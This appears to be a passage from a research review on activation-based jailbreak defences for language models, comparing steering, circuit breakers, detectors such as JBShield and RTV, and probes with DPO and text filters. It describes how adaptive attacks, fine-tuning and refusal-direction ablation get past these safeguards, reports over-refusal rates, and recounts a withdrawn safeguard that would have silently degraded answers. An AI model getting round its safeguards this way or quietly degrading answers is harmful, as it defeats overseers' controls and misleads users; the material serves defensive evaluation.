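Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Similarly, Wang and Veitch found that their probed heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions but had none in written answers. A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of fixed answers that the model might never write. Studies of defences should therefore include written answers to both harmful and ordinary requests.

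Researchers should amplify a component as well as suppress it. Amplifying a component that promotes harmful answers should make them more common. If suppression stops harmful answers only by damaging the model, amplification may stop them too. This test would also catch the mistake in the three-token example, where the high-scoring component supported refusal. TraceRouter passed amplification and random-unit tests, but only on image models.

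Researchers should choose components on one set of prompts and test the defence on another, preferably one that covers other kinds of harm. Otherwise they may pick components that respond to particular words, which is a real risk when paired prompts differ in a word, such as "bomb" in one and "book" in the other.

To test whether locating a behaviour shows where to intervene, researchers could apply the design of Hase and colleagues to refusal. They would take perhaps 100 equal-sized sets of heads or neurons, spread across the layers, and measure each set's causal effect on harmful answers. They would then build the same kind of defence at every set, with the same data and amount of training, and adjust each defence's strength until all the defended models refused equally many harmless requests. Finally, they would measure how many unfamiliar jailbreaks each defence stopped, and whether a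 set's causal effect predicted this number better than its layer depth alone.

They would need to do this once with a simple intervention, such as scaling activations by a fixed factor, and once with a trained one. Wang and Veitch's results suggest that location will matter more for simple interventions, because training can make up for a poor choice of heads. If that holds for refusal, tracing would be worth the effort for developers who want a defence that needs no training, and those who plan to train one could start with heads chosen at random.

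## Does the protection survive new attacks and further training?

A defence can act on the right part of a model and still fail once attackers have studied it and changed their methods. Anyone who holds the weights can also train the model further. Most success rates in this field, however, come from fixed lists of attacks, many older than the defence.

### Fixed lists and adaptive tests

Suppose a defence stops all 100 attacks on a list. If future attacks were random draws from the same source, the true success rate would probably be below 3%. But attackers don't draw at random. They keep the attempts that come closest, change them and try again. Even plain repetition helps them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 works is

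1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows how the defence works, sees how the system responds, and has plenty of computing power. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* to defeat 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, with success rates above 90% against most. They attribute this partly to training on fixed sets of attacks. That can't fully explain the failure of circuit breakers, which are trained on harmful answers rather than attacks.

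Running an old automatic attack such as GCG unchanged doesn't count as an adaptive attack, because nobody designed it to beat the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence isn't secure if a rented cluster of processors can beat it in a day, even if the attack is expensive.

Prompt injection defences also weaken when attackers adapt to them. *CounterSteer* let through more than twice as many attacks on one model when the attacker could keep rewriting them, and an attack refined against *Heads of Security* eventually succeeded on half of its test cases. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held used a filter in ordinary program code to check each reply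 before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks tried to extract secrets, though, and a program can probably recognise a known secret more easily than harmful advice.

### JBShield's two-part rule

JBShield, a jailbreak detector, looks for two concepts in the activation at the prompt's last token. A toxic direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A jailbreak direction separates one type of jailbreak from plain harmful requests. To get the toxic score, JBShield subtracts the average harmless activation from the prompt's activation and takes the cosine with the toxic direction. The jailbreak score works the same way, with the average harmful activation as the starting point. JBShield flags a prompt only if

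toxic score ≥ T₁ and jailbreak score ≥ T₂

With invented scores and both thresholds at 0.3, the rule works like this:

| Prompt | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| Plain harmful request | 0.6 | 0.1 | No |
| Familiar jailbreak | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Adapted jailbreak | 0.2 | 0.8 | No |

Missing the plain harmful request does little damage, because the model normally refuses it anyway. Missing the adapted jailbreak is more serious. It has the highest jailbreak score in the table but goes undetected because its other score is low.

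JBShield's developers reported that no GCG attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B, even when they modified the attack to evade the detector. They gave few details of the modified attack, so Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed their own with full knowledge of the defence. Their attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five settings, and 53.4% in the setting where it worked best. These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. Counting all 100 requests in each setting gives an average of about 43%.

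As in the last row of the table, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold in every attack, while the toxic score nearly always fell below its own. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt didn't help, as the attack success rate stayed between 43.6% and 64.1%. JBShield also has a steering component, which strengthens the toxic signal and weakens the jailbreak signal whenever it detects them. With steering, 23.5% to 30.7% of the attacks still succeeded.

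### Rebuilding the detector

Derya and Sunar noticed that their attack prompts had an unusual refusal signal. At layer 18 it lay between the typical values for harmless and harmful prompts, and by layer 32 it had moved towards the harmful side. The signal for ordinary prompts of either kind was more consistent from layer to layer.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), checks this consistency by measuring the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. RTV compares the resulting 15 numbers with those from 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, and flags the prompt if its numbers are unlike both groups, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

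The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each number usually varies and which numbers usually vary together. Suppose a fingerprint has only two numbers, one from layer 18 and one from layer 32. Among harmless prompts, both average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and their correlation is 0.8, so when one is high the other usually is too. Two new prompts have the fingerprints (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1). Both lie the same straight-line distance from the average, about 0.14, but the second breaks the usual pattern. For two numbers, the Mahalanobis distance is

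d = √[(u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)]

where u and v are the deviations from the average, counted in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation. The first prompt has u = v = 1, so d = √(0.4 / 0.36) ≈ 1.05. The second has u = 1 and v = −1, so d = √(3.6 / 0.36) ≈ 3.16. With a threshold of 3, only the second counts as an outlier of this group.

For 15 numbers, the formula becomes

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

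Here f is the fingerprint, μ is the group's average, and the matrix Σ holds the variances and covariances. RTV calculates the distance to each group, keeps the smaller distance, and sets the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary prompts exceed it.

RTV caught all 164 attack prompts that Derya and Sunar had made against JBShield. This is not very surprising, because they had designed RTV around the pattern in such prompts. New attacks made with full knowledge of RTV succeeded at most 7% of the time and took about 13 times as many search steps, which is more impressive. These attacks had to weaken the refusal signal to get a harmful answer while keeping that signal looking normal to avoid detection.

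On standard jailbreaks, JBShield actually did better. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each defence detected.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98 | 88 |
| AutoDAN | 97 | 72 |
| PAIR | 77 | 58 |
| Average of nine standard attacks | 95 | 90 |
| Attack adapted to JBShield | about 0 | 100 |

A developer who compared the two defences only on the standard attacks would have chosen JBShield. It had an advantage on those attacks because it learns from 30 examples of each type of jailbreak.

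The 7% figure is probably not RTV's worst case either. RTV missed 42% of PAIR prompts, which read like ordinary requests and need no knowledge of the defence. Some of the missed prompts may not have produced a harmful answer, but an attacker would sensibly start with prompts like these. Derya and Sunar tested only one model. They note that earlier attacks fooled Mahalanobis detectors that use raw activations, and they leave open whether such attacks would fool RTV.

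### Longer conversations and combined defences

The original tests of circuit breakers used single requests. In June 2026, *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues) tested circuit breakers against five attacks that approach a harmful goal over several turns. Such attacks often use a second language model as a judge to score each reply, so the attacker knows whether the last message helped.

The researchers' own defence, D-Judge, interferes with this feedback by rewording every reply before the attacker receives it. The rewording keeps the meaning but changes how harmful the reply looks to a judge. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B as percentages. The researchers judged success on the replies before rewording.

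| Defence | Average | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 23.9 | 61.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 17.0 | 12.9 | 23.4 |
| Output rewriting | 10.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 |
| Both | 3.0 | 0.6 | 5.7 |

Circuit breakers stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But 17.0% of attacks still succeeded, well above the 3.8% average in the original tests on the same model.

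Combining the two defences worked slightly better than it would if they acted independently. Circuit breakers let through 37% of the attacks that succeed without a defence, and rewriting lets through 23%. If the two were independent, together they would let through about 9%, for an attack success rate of 4.0%. The measured rate was 3.0%. This makes sense because one defence changes the model's internal states and the other changes what the attacker learns. Similar defences are likely to share weaknesses, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of several detectors.

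The averages understate the risk, because an attacker can try all five methods on the same request. The share of requests for which at least one method works can't be lower than the strongest method's rate or higher than the sum of all five rates. That range is 23.4% to 85.1% with circuit breakers and 5.7% to 15.1% with both defences.

No one adapted the attacks to the combination either. Gong and colleagues did test attacks adapted to rewriting alone, using GPT-4o. Rewriting reduced the strongest attack's success rate from 73.0% to 17.0%, partly because it often misled the judge into declaring success too early. When the attacker continued despite the judge's verdict, the success rate was 30.8%. Rewriting is also unlikely to help if the attacker first perfects the prompts on another model.

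This defence also has drawbacks for ordinary users. A second model has to rewrite every reply, and GPT-4's conversation score fell from 8.99 to 8.34. The standard version also makes replies sound more harmful than they were, which seems inappropriate when the question is innocent. A version that makes them sound milder protected less well, and the strongest attack succeeded in 34.8% of attempts against it.

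### Fine-tuning after the defence

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well defences survive further training. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some, they removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data. They trained others on all the data and then applied circuit breakers, with or without latent adversarial training. Before any tampering, both approaches reduced hazardous knowledge about equally well.

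The researchers then fine-tuned the models on general encyclopedia text. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, although the text had nothing to do with dangerous biology. The models trained on filtered data showed no gain in dangerous knowledge. Their protection also held through up to 10,000 steps of training on biology texts, about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo defences added after the main training. This fits the earlier evidence that retraining tends to block an ability without removing it. Because the models trained on filtered data never learned the material, they had no blocked ability for further training to restore.

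Models trained on filtered data could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included a document with the answer. Circuit breakers made this attack harder, so combining them with filtering covered more attacks than either defence alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with such a document in the prompt. Filtering also has to happen before the main training, so it can't repair an existing model.

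Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, studied refusal instead of knowledge. They tested 21 public models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning. For each model and attack, they searched through 40 training configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the MMLU-Pro score by more than 10%. Without this limit, one attack made Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests but cut its score from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged would be little use to an attacker.

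On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Llama-3-8B averaged 0.85 under malicious tampering, both without a defence and with CRL, a newer relative of circuit breakers. CRL helped a little against harmless fine-tuning, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious tampering, the undefended model refused 10% of harmful requests, while the versions with circuit breakers, LAT, ReFAT and CRL refused between about 9% and 13%.

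TAR, the tamper-resistant training method of Tamirisa and colleagues, was the exception, with a 38% refusal rate. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model, so some of its remaining safety may come from lost capability.

Some defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. Tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score after the weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but neither defence got the score below 0.82 on any model against the full attack. Such defences may therefore be useful when a customer's data accidentally includes harmful examples, but not against someone determined to remove the safeguards.

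### Does matching representations make refusal harder to remove?

Someone with the weights can also remove refusal directly, by finding its direction and projecting it out. In November 2026, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026), in *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, tested a defence against this. Their training penalises the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations, which usually serves as the refusal direction:

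L_mean = the average over layers of ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖₁

In the earlier example, this difference was (3, 0, 2), so the penalty is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. If training moves both averages to (2, 2, 1), the penalty is zero and subtraction no longer gives a direction. The model must then tell the two kinds of prompt apart in some other way. A second loss, called distillation, keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original model, so that it doesn't start refusing everything.

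The researchers tested the defence by removing one direction, searching the altered model for the next, and repeating this until the model refused clearly fewer than 30% of harmful prompts. The table shows how many directions they had to remove.

| Test | Original model | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, last fifth of layers excluded | 4 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, all layers | More than 20 | 3 |
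| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1 |

The seemingly clear success in the first row depends on a standard search procedure that leaves out the last layers. Searching all the layers reversed the result, apparently because the matched model had moved part of its refusal signal into the layers that the standard search ignores. An attacker would try both searches and use whichever worked better, needing 4 directions for the original model and 3 for the matched one.

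Surprisingly, a wider search did worse on the original model. The search picks one direction at a time, and a good first choice can lead to poor later ones. Merchan and colleagues therefore also optimised several directions together for each model. With four of these directions removed, the matched model refused 22.2% of harmful prompts and the original refused 31.2%, so matching again gave no advantage.

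The study also shows that over-refusal can look like robustness. One matched model trained without distillation kept refusing after losing 20 directions, but even before that it refused 13.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 7.8% for the original model. ReFAT resisted the optimised directions better than matching did, but it refused more than 20% of harmless prompts. These results come from small models with one training run per version. Even if the increase from 4 directions to 11 is real, an attacker would need little extra computing to overcome it.

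### Served models and public weights

These results matter less to a company that serves a model behind an interface, since its users can't edit activations or remove an adapter. The company can run a detector such as RTV, reword replies, limit repeated attempts, and recheck the model after each customer's fine-tuning. If an attack gets through, the company can change the defence the same day.

None of this is available once the weights are public. Users can leave out the detector, and the developer can't recall the copies. Only protection built into the weights remains, and the tests by Hossain and colleagues suggest that it doesn't last long against deliberate tampering. Circuit breakers can therefore be a useful layer of defence in a hosted model but offer little security in one with public weights.

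Resistance to fine-tuning isn't enough to protect open-weight models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that attackers are likely to first try tampering that takes fewer resources and needs no training, and that this can get past safeguards built to resist fine-tuning. The study proposes removing refusal during safety training, as ReFAT does, and combining this with other safeguards.

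### The minimum test

A claim that a served model is robust should rest on at least the following:

- The attackers know the whole defence, including any detectors, and can adjust their attacks to its responses.
- They use several automated methods and human testers, in both single requests and long conversations. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human testers together succeeded in all of them.
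- They keep going until extra attempts hardly raise the success rate.
- A request counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, and people check a sample of the automatic judge's decisions.
- The undefended model faces the same attacks, and the researchers report over-refusal and ordinary performance for both versions.

If a model's weights are public, the test should also include harmless fine-tuning, harmful fine-tuning with a search over training settings, and removing refusal directions from every layer. It should also combine these attacks, and count only attacks that leave the model useful. People other than the defence's developers should run the test. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences lasted only several hundred.

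Passing such a test can't prove that a defence is secure, because a better attack may exist. A claim about its security should state the attackers' access and effort. For example, a paper could report that people with full knowledge of the defence and 10,000 attempts per request broke it on 4% of requests.

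## Do they improve on ordinary safety training and text filters?

Most papers on internal defences compare a new method with the undefended model and with other internal methods. In the main AlphaSteer tests, for example, every competing defence was another form of steering. But developers can already train a model further on good and bad answers and put a text filter in front of it, so an internal defence is worth adding only if it stops something these methods miss or costs less.

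Some earlier results favour the ordinary methods. NPO, which trains on outputs alone, let through fewer text attacks than RepBend, and filtering the training data held up longer under fine-tuning than circuit breakers. The most direct evidence comes from Guan and colleagues, who in September 2026 tested both kinds of safeguard on the same models with the same training data and judge.

### DPO against three kinds of steering

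The comparison used the open chat models Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Every method used the same 5,406 training examples, each with a prompt, a safe answer and an unsafe one.

DPO, the ordinary method, makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely, relative to the original model. For each example, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(p(safe) / p₀(safe)) − log(p(unsafe) / p₀(unsafe))])

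Here p is the probability the model being trained gives to the whole answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. β was 0.1. The formula has no term for activations. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the bracketed term becomes log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626.

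The steering methods differ in how they change the activations:

- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a difference in means, here between the ends of the safe answers and the ends of the unsafe ones.
- Probe-based steering trains a linear classifier to tell safe answers from unsafe ones and adds the classifier's weight vector.
- Flow steering trains a small network to carry the activations of unsafe answers towards those of safe ones. At run time it moves the activation in three short steps, h ← h + (0.7/3) v(h, t), and recalculates the velocity v each time. If v is (3, 0, 0), one step adds 0.7 to the first number.

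Guan and colleagues attacked each version with two fixed jailbreaks, a role-play called AIM and an instruction that suppresses refusals. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 harmless examples and repeated the tests, without redoing the DPO or recalculating the steering. They measured over-refusal on XSTest. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models, before and after this fine-tuning.

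| Method | AIM success | Refusal-suppression success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 → 73.5 | 28.8 → 39.4 | 20.5 → 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 → 43.6 | 1.7 → 14.9 | 27.7 → 17.5 |
| CAA | 40.7 → 73.9 | 29.1 → 39.8 | 21.7 → 16.4 |
| Probe-based | 40.9 → 73.5 | 28.9 → 39.1 | 20.3 → 16.4 |
| Flow | 30.8 → 60.2 | 19.8 → 35.8 | 28.1 → 30.8 |

DPO had by far the lowest average before fine-tuning and still had the lowest afterwards. CAA and probe-based steering had almost no effect. Flow helped somewhat, but it raised over-refusal as much as DPO did and lowered the average MMLU score from 65.9% to 61.6%.

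The averages hide large differences between models. DPO's extra refusals came almost entirely from the smallest model, where over-refusal rose from 47.6% to 69.2%, while on Llama over-refusal fell slightly. The 43.6% figure after fine-tuning is the average of 2.9% on Llama, 41.0% on the small Qwen model and 86.9% on the larger one, where DPO's protection against AIM had nearly disappeared.

Flow's durability was just as uneven. On Llama, AIM's success rate fell from 15.3% to 9.9% after fine-tuning. But when Guan and colleagues applied Flow at an earlier layer, which had worked better before fine-tuning, the rate rose from 7.7% to 71.2%. A developer therefore can't tell from tests run before an update which setting will still work after it.

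DPO also generalised well across kinds of harm. Training Llama only on examples of physical harm reduced attack success on general harmful requests from 37.3% to 8.0%.

### What the comparison leaves out

Guan and colleagues did not test circuit breakers, RepBend, latent adversarial training or any pathway method, so their results can't be used to compare DPO with these methods. RepBend has outperformed training on outputs against attacks on input vectors, and latent adversarial training has done so when the attacker supplied the opening words.

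The comparison also used atypical refusal vectors, taken from the ends of safe and unsafe answers, whereas AlphaSteer's came from prompts that the model refused or answered. This difference seems to matter. When Guan and colleagues strengthened CAA at one layer of Llama, attack success rose from 38.8% to 61.8% and over-refusal fell from 11.5% to 2.0%, so the supposedly safe direction made the model more compliant. The fixed refusal vector in the AlphaSteer tests instead made the same model refuse far too much. The poor CAA result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of building the vectors than against steering in general.

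Steering did better when data was scarce. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal suppression succeeded 34.9% of the time with no added safeguard. The next table shows its success rates after training on different numbers of high-quality examples, each pairing a clearly safe answer with a clearly unsafe one.

| Examples | DPO | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9 | 31.8 |
| 200 | 33.5 | 27.4 |
| 500 | 28.8 | 27.6 |
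| 1,000 | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| 2,000 | 12.8 | 26.9 |
| 5,406 | 0.3 | 25.6 |

Flow performed best with up to 500 examples, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. This advantage would matter mainly for a new hazard with few examples, since a developer who can collect 2,000 will do better with DPO. DPO's results also depended on the quality of the examples. When it used all 63,094 examples in the original collection, 9.9% of attacks succeeded, far more than with the 5,406 selected ones. AttentionSwitch, which rescales attention heads, rejected most harmful prompts after training on only 30 examples, so other internal methods may use small datasets better than Flow does.

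### What strong protection costs in refusals

Park and colleagues compared ASGuard, which weakens the attention heads that a known jailbreak relies on, with retraining methods and ordinary training. Each cell below gives the success rate of past-tense attacks, followed by the share of harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests that the model refused. The two fine-tuning rows show results for ordinary supervised training in which 5% or 30% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests and the rest were normal conversations.

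| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 / 28.9 | 51 / 12.9 | 38 / 70.5 | 28 / 43.5 |
| Fine-tuning, 5% | 21 / 50.8 | 47 / 38.8 | 0 / 89.0 | 21 / 57.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 30% | 3 / 80.3 | 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 94.9 | 8 / 91.8 |
| DPO | 38 / 33.2 | 49 / 15.0 | 37 / 66.8 | 25 / 48.3 |
| Refusal steering | 41 / 29.7 | 46 / 12.8 | 34 / 70.7 | 22 / 43.2 |
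| Circuit breakers | 0 / 84.8 | 47 / 13.1 | 36 / 71.1 | 20 / 43.1 |
| RepBend | 11 / 77.9 | 30 / 12.2 | 27 / 84.7 | 23 / 42.8 |
| ASGuard | 8 / 66.8 | 8 / 70.5 | 19 / 88.0 | 9 / 69.2 |

Every method that pushed attack success below 10%, whether ordinary fine-tuning or an internal method, also raised over-refusal by at least 18 percentage points. ASGuard usually raised it less than the heavier fine-tuning did, but still increased Qwen's over-refusal rate from 12.9% to 70.5%. Smaller reductions in attack success sometimes came without extra refusals. For example, RepBend cut attack success on Qwen from 51% to 30%.

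Circuit breakers stopped every attack on Llama but very few on Qwen or Gemma, so a result on one model is weak evidence about another. DPO was also far weaker here than in the tests by Guan and colleagues, even on the same version of Llama. The two sets of tests used different attacks and training data, and "ordinary safety training" is evidently not a fixed standard for judging internal methods.

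Training against a different attack, GCG, was an exception. Fine-tuning Llama on refusals of GCG prompts lowered attack success from 15% to 2% and over-refusal from 28.9% to 2.3%. But it also lowered the refusal rate for openly toxic requests from 88.5% to 66.1%, a drop that a developer would have missed by testing only the attack and harmless prompts.

Many comparisons don't measure how often the defended model refuses harmless prompts. The papers on AlphaSteer, NeuroArmor, RepBend, JPU and latent personality alignment report this rate, but those on SafeInt and TraceRouter don't report it for language models. Rates on OR-Bench-Hard shouldn't be compared directly with those on XSTest, because even unmodified Gemma refuses most OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

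### Probes against text monitors

The case for reading activations is stronger than the case for steering them. Guan and colleagues tested four probes and two text monitors on answers that Qwen2.5-32B gave to jailbreaks. The text monitors were a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model and Qwen3Guard, a ready-made 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Their best all-round probe was a rolling probe, which scores every token, averages the scores over each run of 16 tokens, and keeps the highest average. For example, with runs of two tokens and scores of 0, 4, 0, 3, 3, the averages are 2, 2, 1.5 and 3, so the sustained pair at the end counts for more than the isolated 4.

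On complete answers, the text monitors were better, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996 against 0.982 for the best probe, which averaged activations over the whole text. Even a gap this small can produce many false alarms. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of safe answers, the probe caught 98.6% of harmful answers and flagged 19.0% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 96.8% and flagged 5.6%. Among 10,000 answers of which 10 are harmful, that would mean about 1,900 false alarms from the probe and 560 from Qwen3Guard. The researchers set the thresholds using only 51 safe answers, which helps explain why the probe flagged far more than 5%.

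Probes compared better when they checked answers as the model wrote them. The rolling probe caught 91.3% of harmful answers, typically a seventh of the way through the text, and wrongly flagged 1.7% of safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8%, usually within the first 4% of the text, but wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers. The fine-tuned monitor caught only 57.5% of harmful answers.

The probe's clearest advantage is how little extra computation it needs. Qwen3Guard needed more than 750,000 times as much as the rolling probe because it has to process the text from scratch, whereas the probe reuses activations the model has already computed. This advantage disappears if the developer has to run the text through a separate model to get the activations. When Guan and colleagues did this for answers from a small reasoning model, the rolling probe's AUROC also fell to 0.887, compared with 0.955 for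 the fine-tuned text monitor.

### Adding an alarm to a trained model

A probe can also offset some of the damage from later training. Guan and colleagues used the rolling probe to score answers from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B models, then either replaced flagged answers with a refusal (blocking) or asked the model to rewrite them safely. Attack success here is averaged over both jailbreaks.

| After harmless fine-tuning | Attack success | Over-refusal |
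|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 50.0 | 10.8 |
| DPO with blocking | 4.2 | 12.4 |
| DPO with rewriting | 4.2 | 12.0 |
| Flow alone | 63.9 | 11.6 |
| Flow with blocking | 5.6 | 12.8 |

Blocking brought attack success slightly below DPO's pre-fine-tuning rate of 5.8% and added few refusals. A third option, steering more strongly whenever the alarm went off, was unreliable and sometimes increased attack success.

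A text filter can make the same repair without reading activations. In a similar test on a smaller DPO model, blocking with either the rolling probe or Qwen3Guard cut AIM's success rate from 18.5% to 2.2%. Qwen3Guard did a little better on refusal suppression, where the attack succeeded 1.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the probe. The probe saved no compute in these tests because the answers had to pass through Qwen2.5-32B first. Blocking also requires the whole answer to be generated before the user sees any of it. None of the attackers tried to fool the monitor.

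### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both use probes in deployed systems, normally together with text classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with language models prompted to classify the same requests. In the table, the overall error gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, and the other columns give the percentage of attacks missed.

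| Monitor | Overall error | Missed in very long prompts | Missed when disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.71 | 55.4 | 41.8 |
| Chosen probe | 2.64 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18 | 99.1 | 47.6 |

The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens, so a short harmful passage barely changes the result. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 999,900 score −1, the average is still about −1. The chosen probe uses the highest score from any ten-token window, so the rest of the prompt can't lower the score.

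The chosen probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models and came close to the best of them overall. But it missed twice as many disguised requests as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They got the lowest error by using the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and sending the uncertain 8% of cases to Flash. This cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything, although the differences in accuracy were within the margins of error.

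Anthropic's version screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude. The training labels apply to whole conversations, which creates a problem, since a harmful conversation may begin innocently. They therefore weight the loss at each token by

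w_t = exp(z_t) / (the sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

where z_t is the probe's score, smoothed over 16 tokens. Three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 1%, 5% and 95%. The training thus concentrates on the passage that looks harmful and hardly penalises the probe for finding the opening harmless.

In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a text classifier. The decision then rests on both:

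final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the result is 0.65. A more confident classifier score of −3 would lower the result to −0.25.

This work also provides the best evidence that activations can help a text filter detect attacks, besides saving compute. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe alone nearly matched the text classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked much better than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and the text classifier could each catch attacks that the other missed. They chose the best weights for the combination on the test data, which slightly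 inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier version that ran a text classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1%. People attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. The attackers could adapt their methods, but the test covered only one narrow subject.

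Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, describes a similar system that covers cyberattacks. When it flags a conversation, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal. On one software exploitation benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns.

Deployed filters also over-refuse. Interconnects' newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called Fable's filters "quite sensitive", although it quoted early company data showing that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85%, mostly to spare users with everyday health and study questions.

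Steering has a much shorter record in deployed models. The first version of the Fable 5 system card, quoted in Willison (2026), described a safeguard that would quietly make the model less useful for developing rival frontier models. The card listed steering vectors, altered prompts and small amounts of fine-tuning as possible methods, and estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested that users would not know when their answers were degraded, and Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model. The dispute was more about secrecy than steering, but it shows a drawback of methods that alter an answer without producing a refusal.

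Even probes can be hard for smaller companies to deploy. In *Undercurrent*, Khatri (2026) notes that most tools for reading activations suit offline research and don't run inside the software that serves models to many users at once. Khatri's open-source library can stop a request before the next token, or run the probe in parallel without delaying the reply. Operators must also decide whether to let an answer through when the probe takes too long.

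### From small models to current ones

Most of the evidence at the scale of current commercial models is about probes. The control tests by Guan and colleagues used models of up to 14 billion weights, and ASGuard's used models of up to 9 billion. A few other internal defences were tested on models of up to about 70 billion weights, but those were open models from 2024.

Model size may change the balance in either direction. In the matched comparison, Flow's side effects were much smaller on the largest model. Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score fell from 57.6% to 43.2%, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose by a point. Asking for a safe rewrite also worked better with larger models. But harmless fine-tuning weakened DPO's protection most on the largest model. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, especially as some of the results come from a single training run.

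Research on false statements also suggests caution about probes. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that in models with more than 410 million weights, a model's confidence in its own output predicted errors at least as well as a probe did. Steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. Hallucination is a different problem from misuse, and the Claude results show that probes can still be useful in a very large model. But a developer should compare a probe with the best signal from the text, because that signal may improve as models do.
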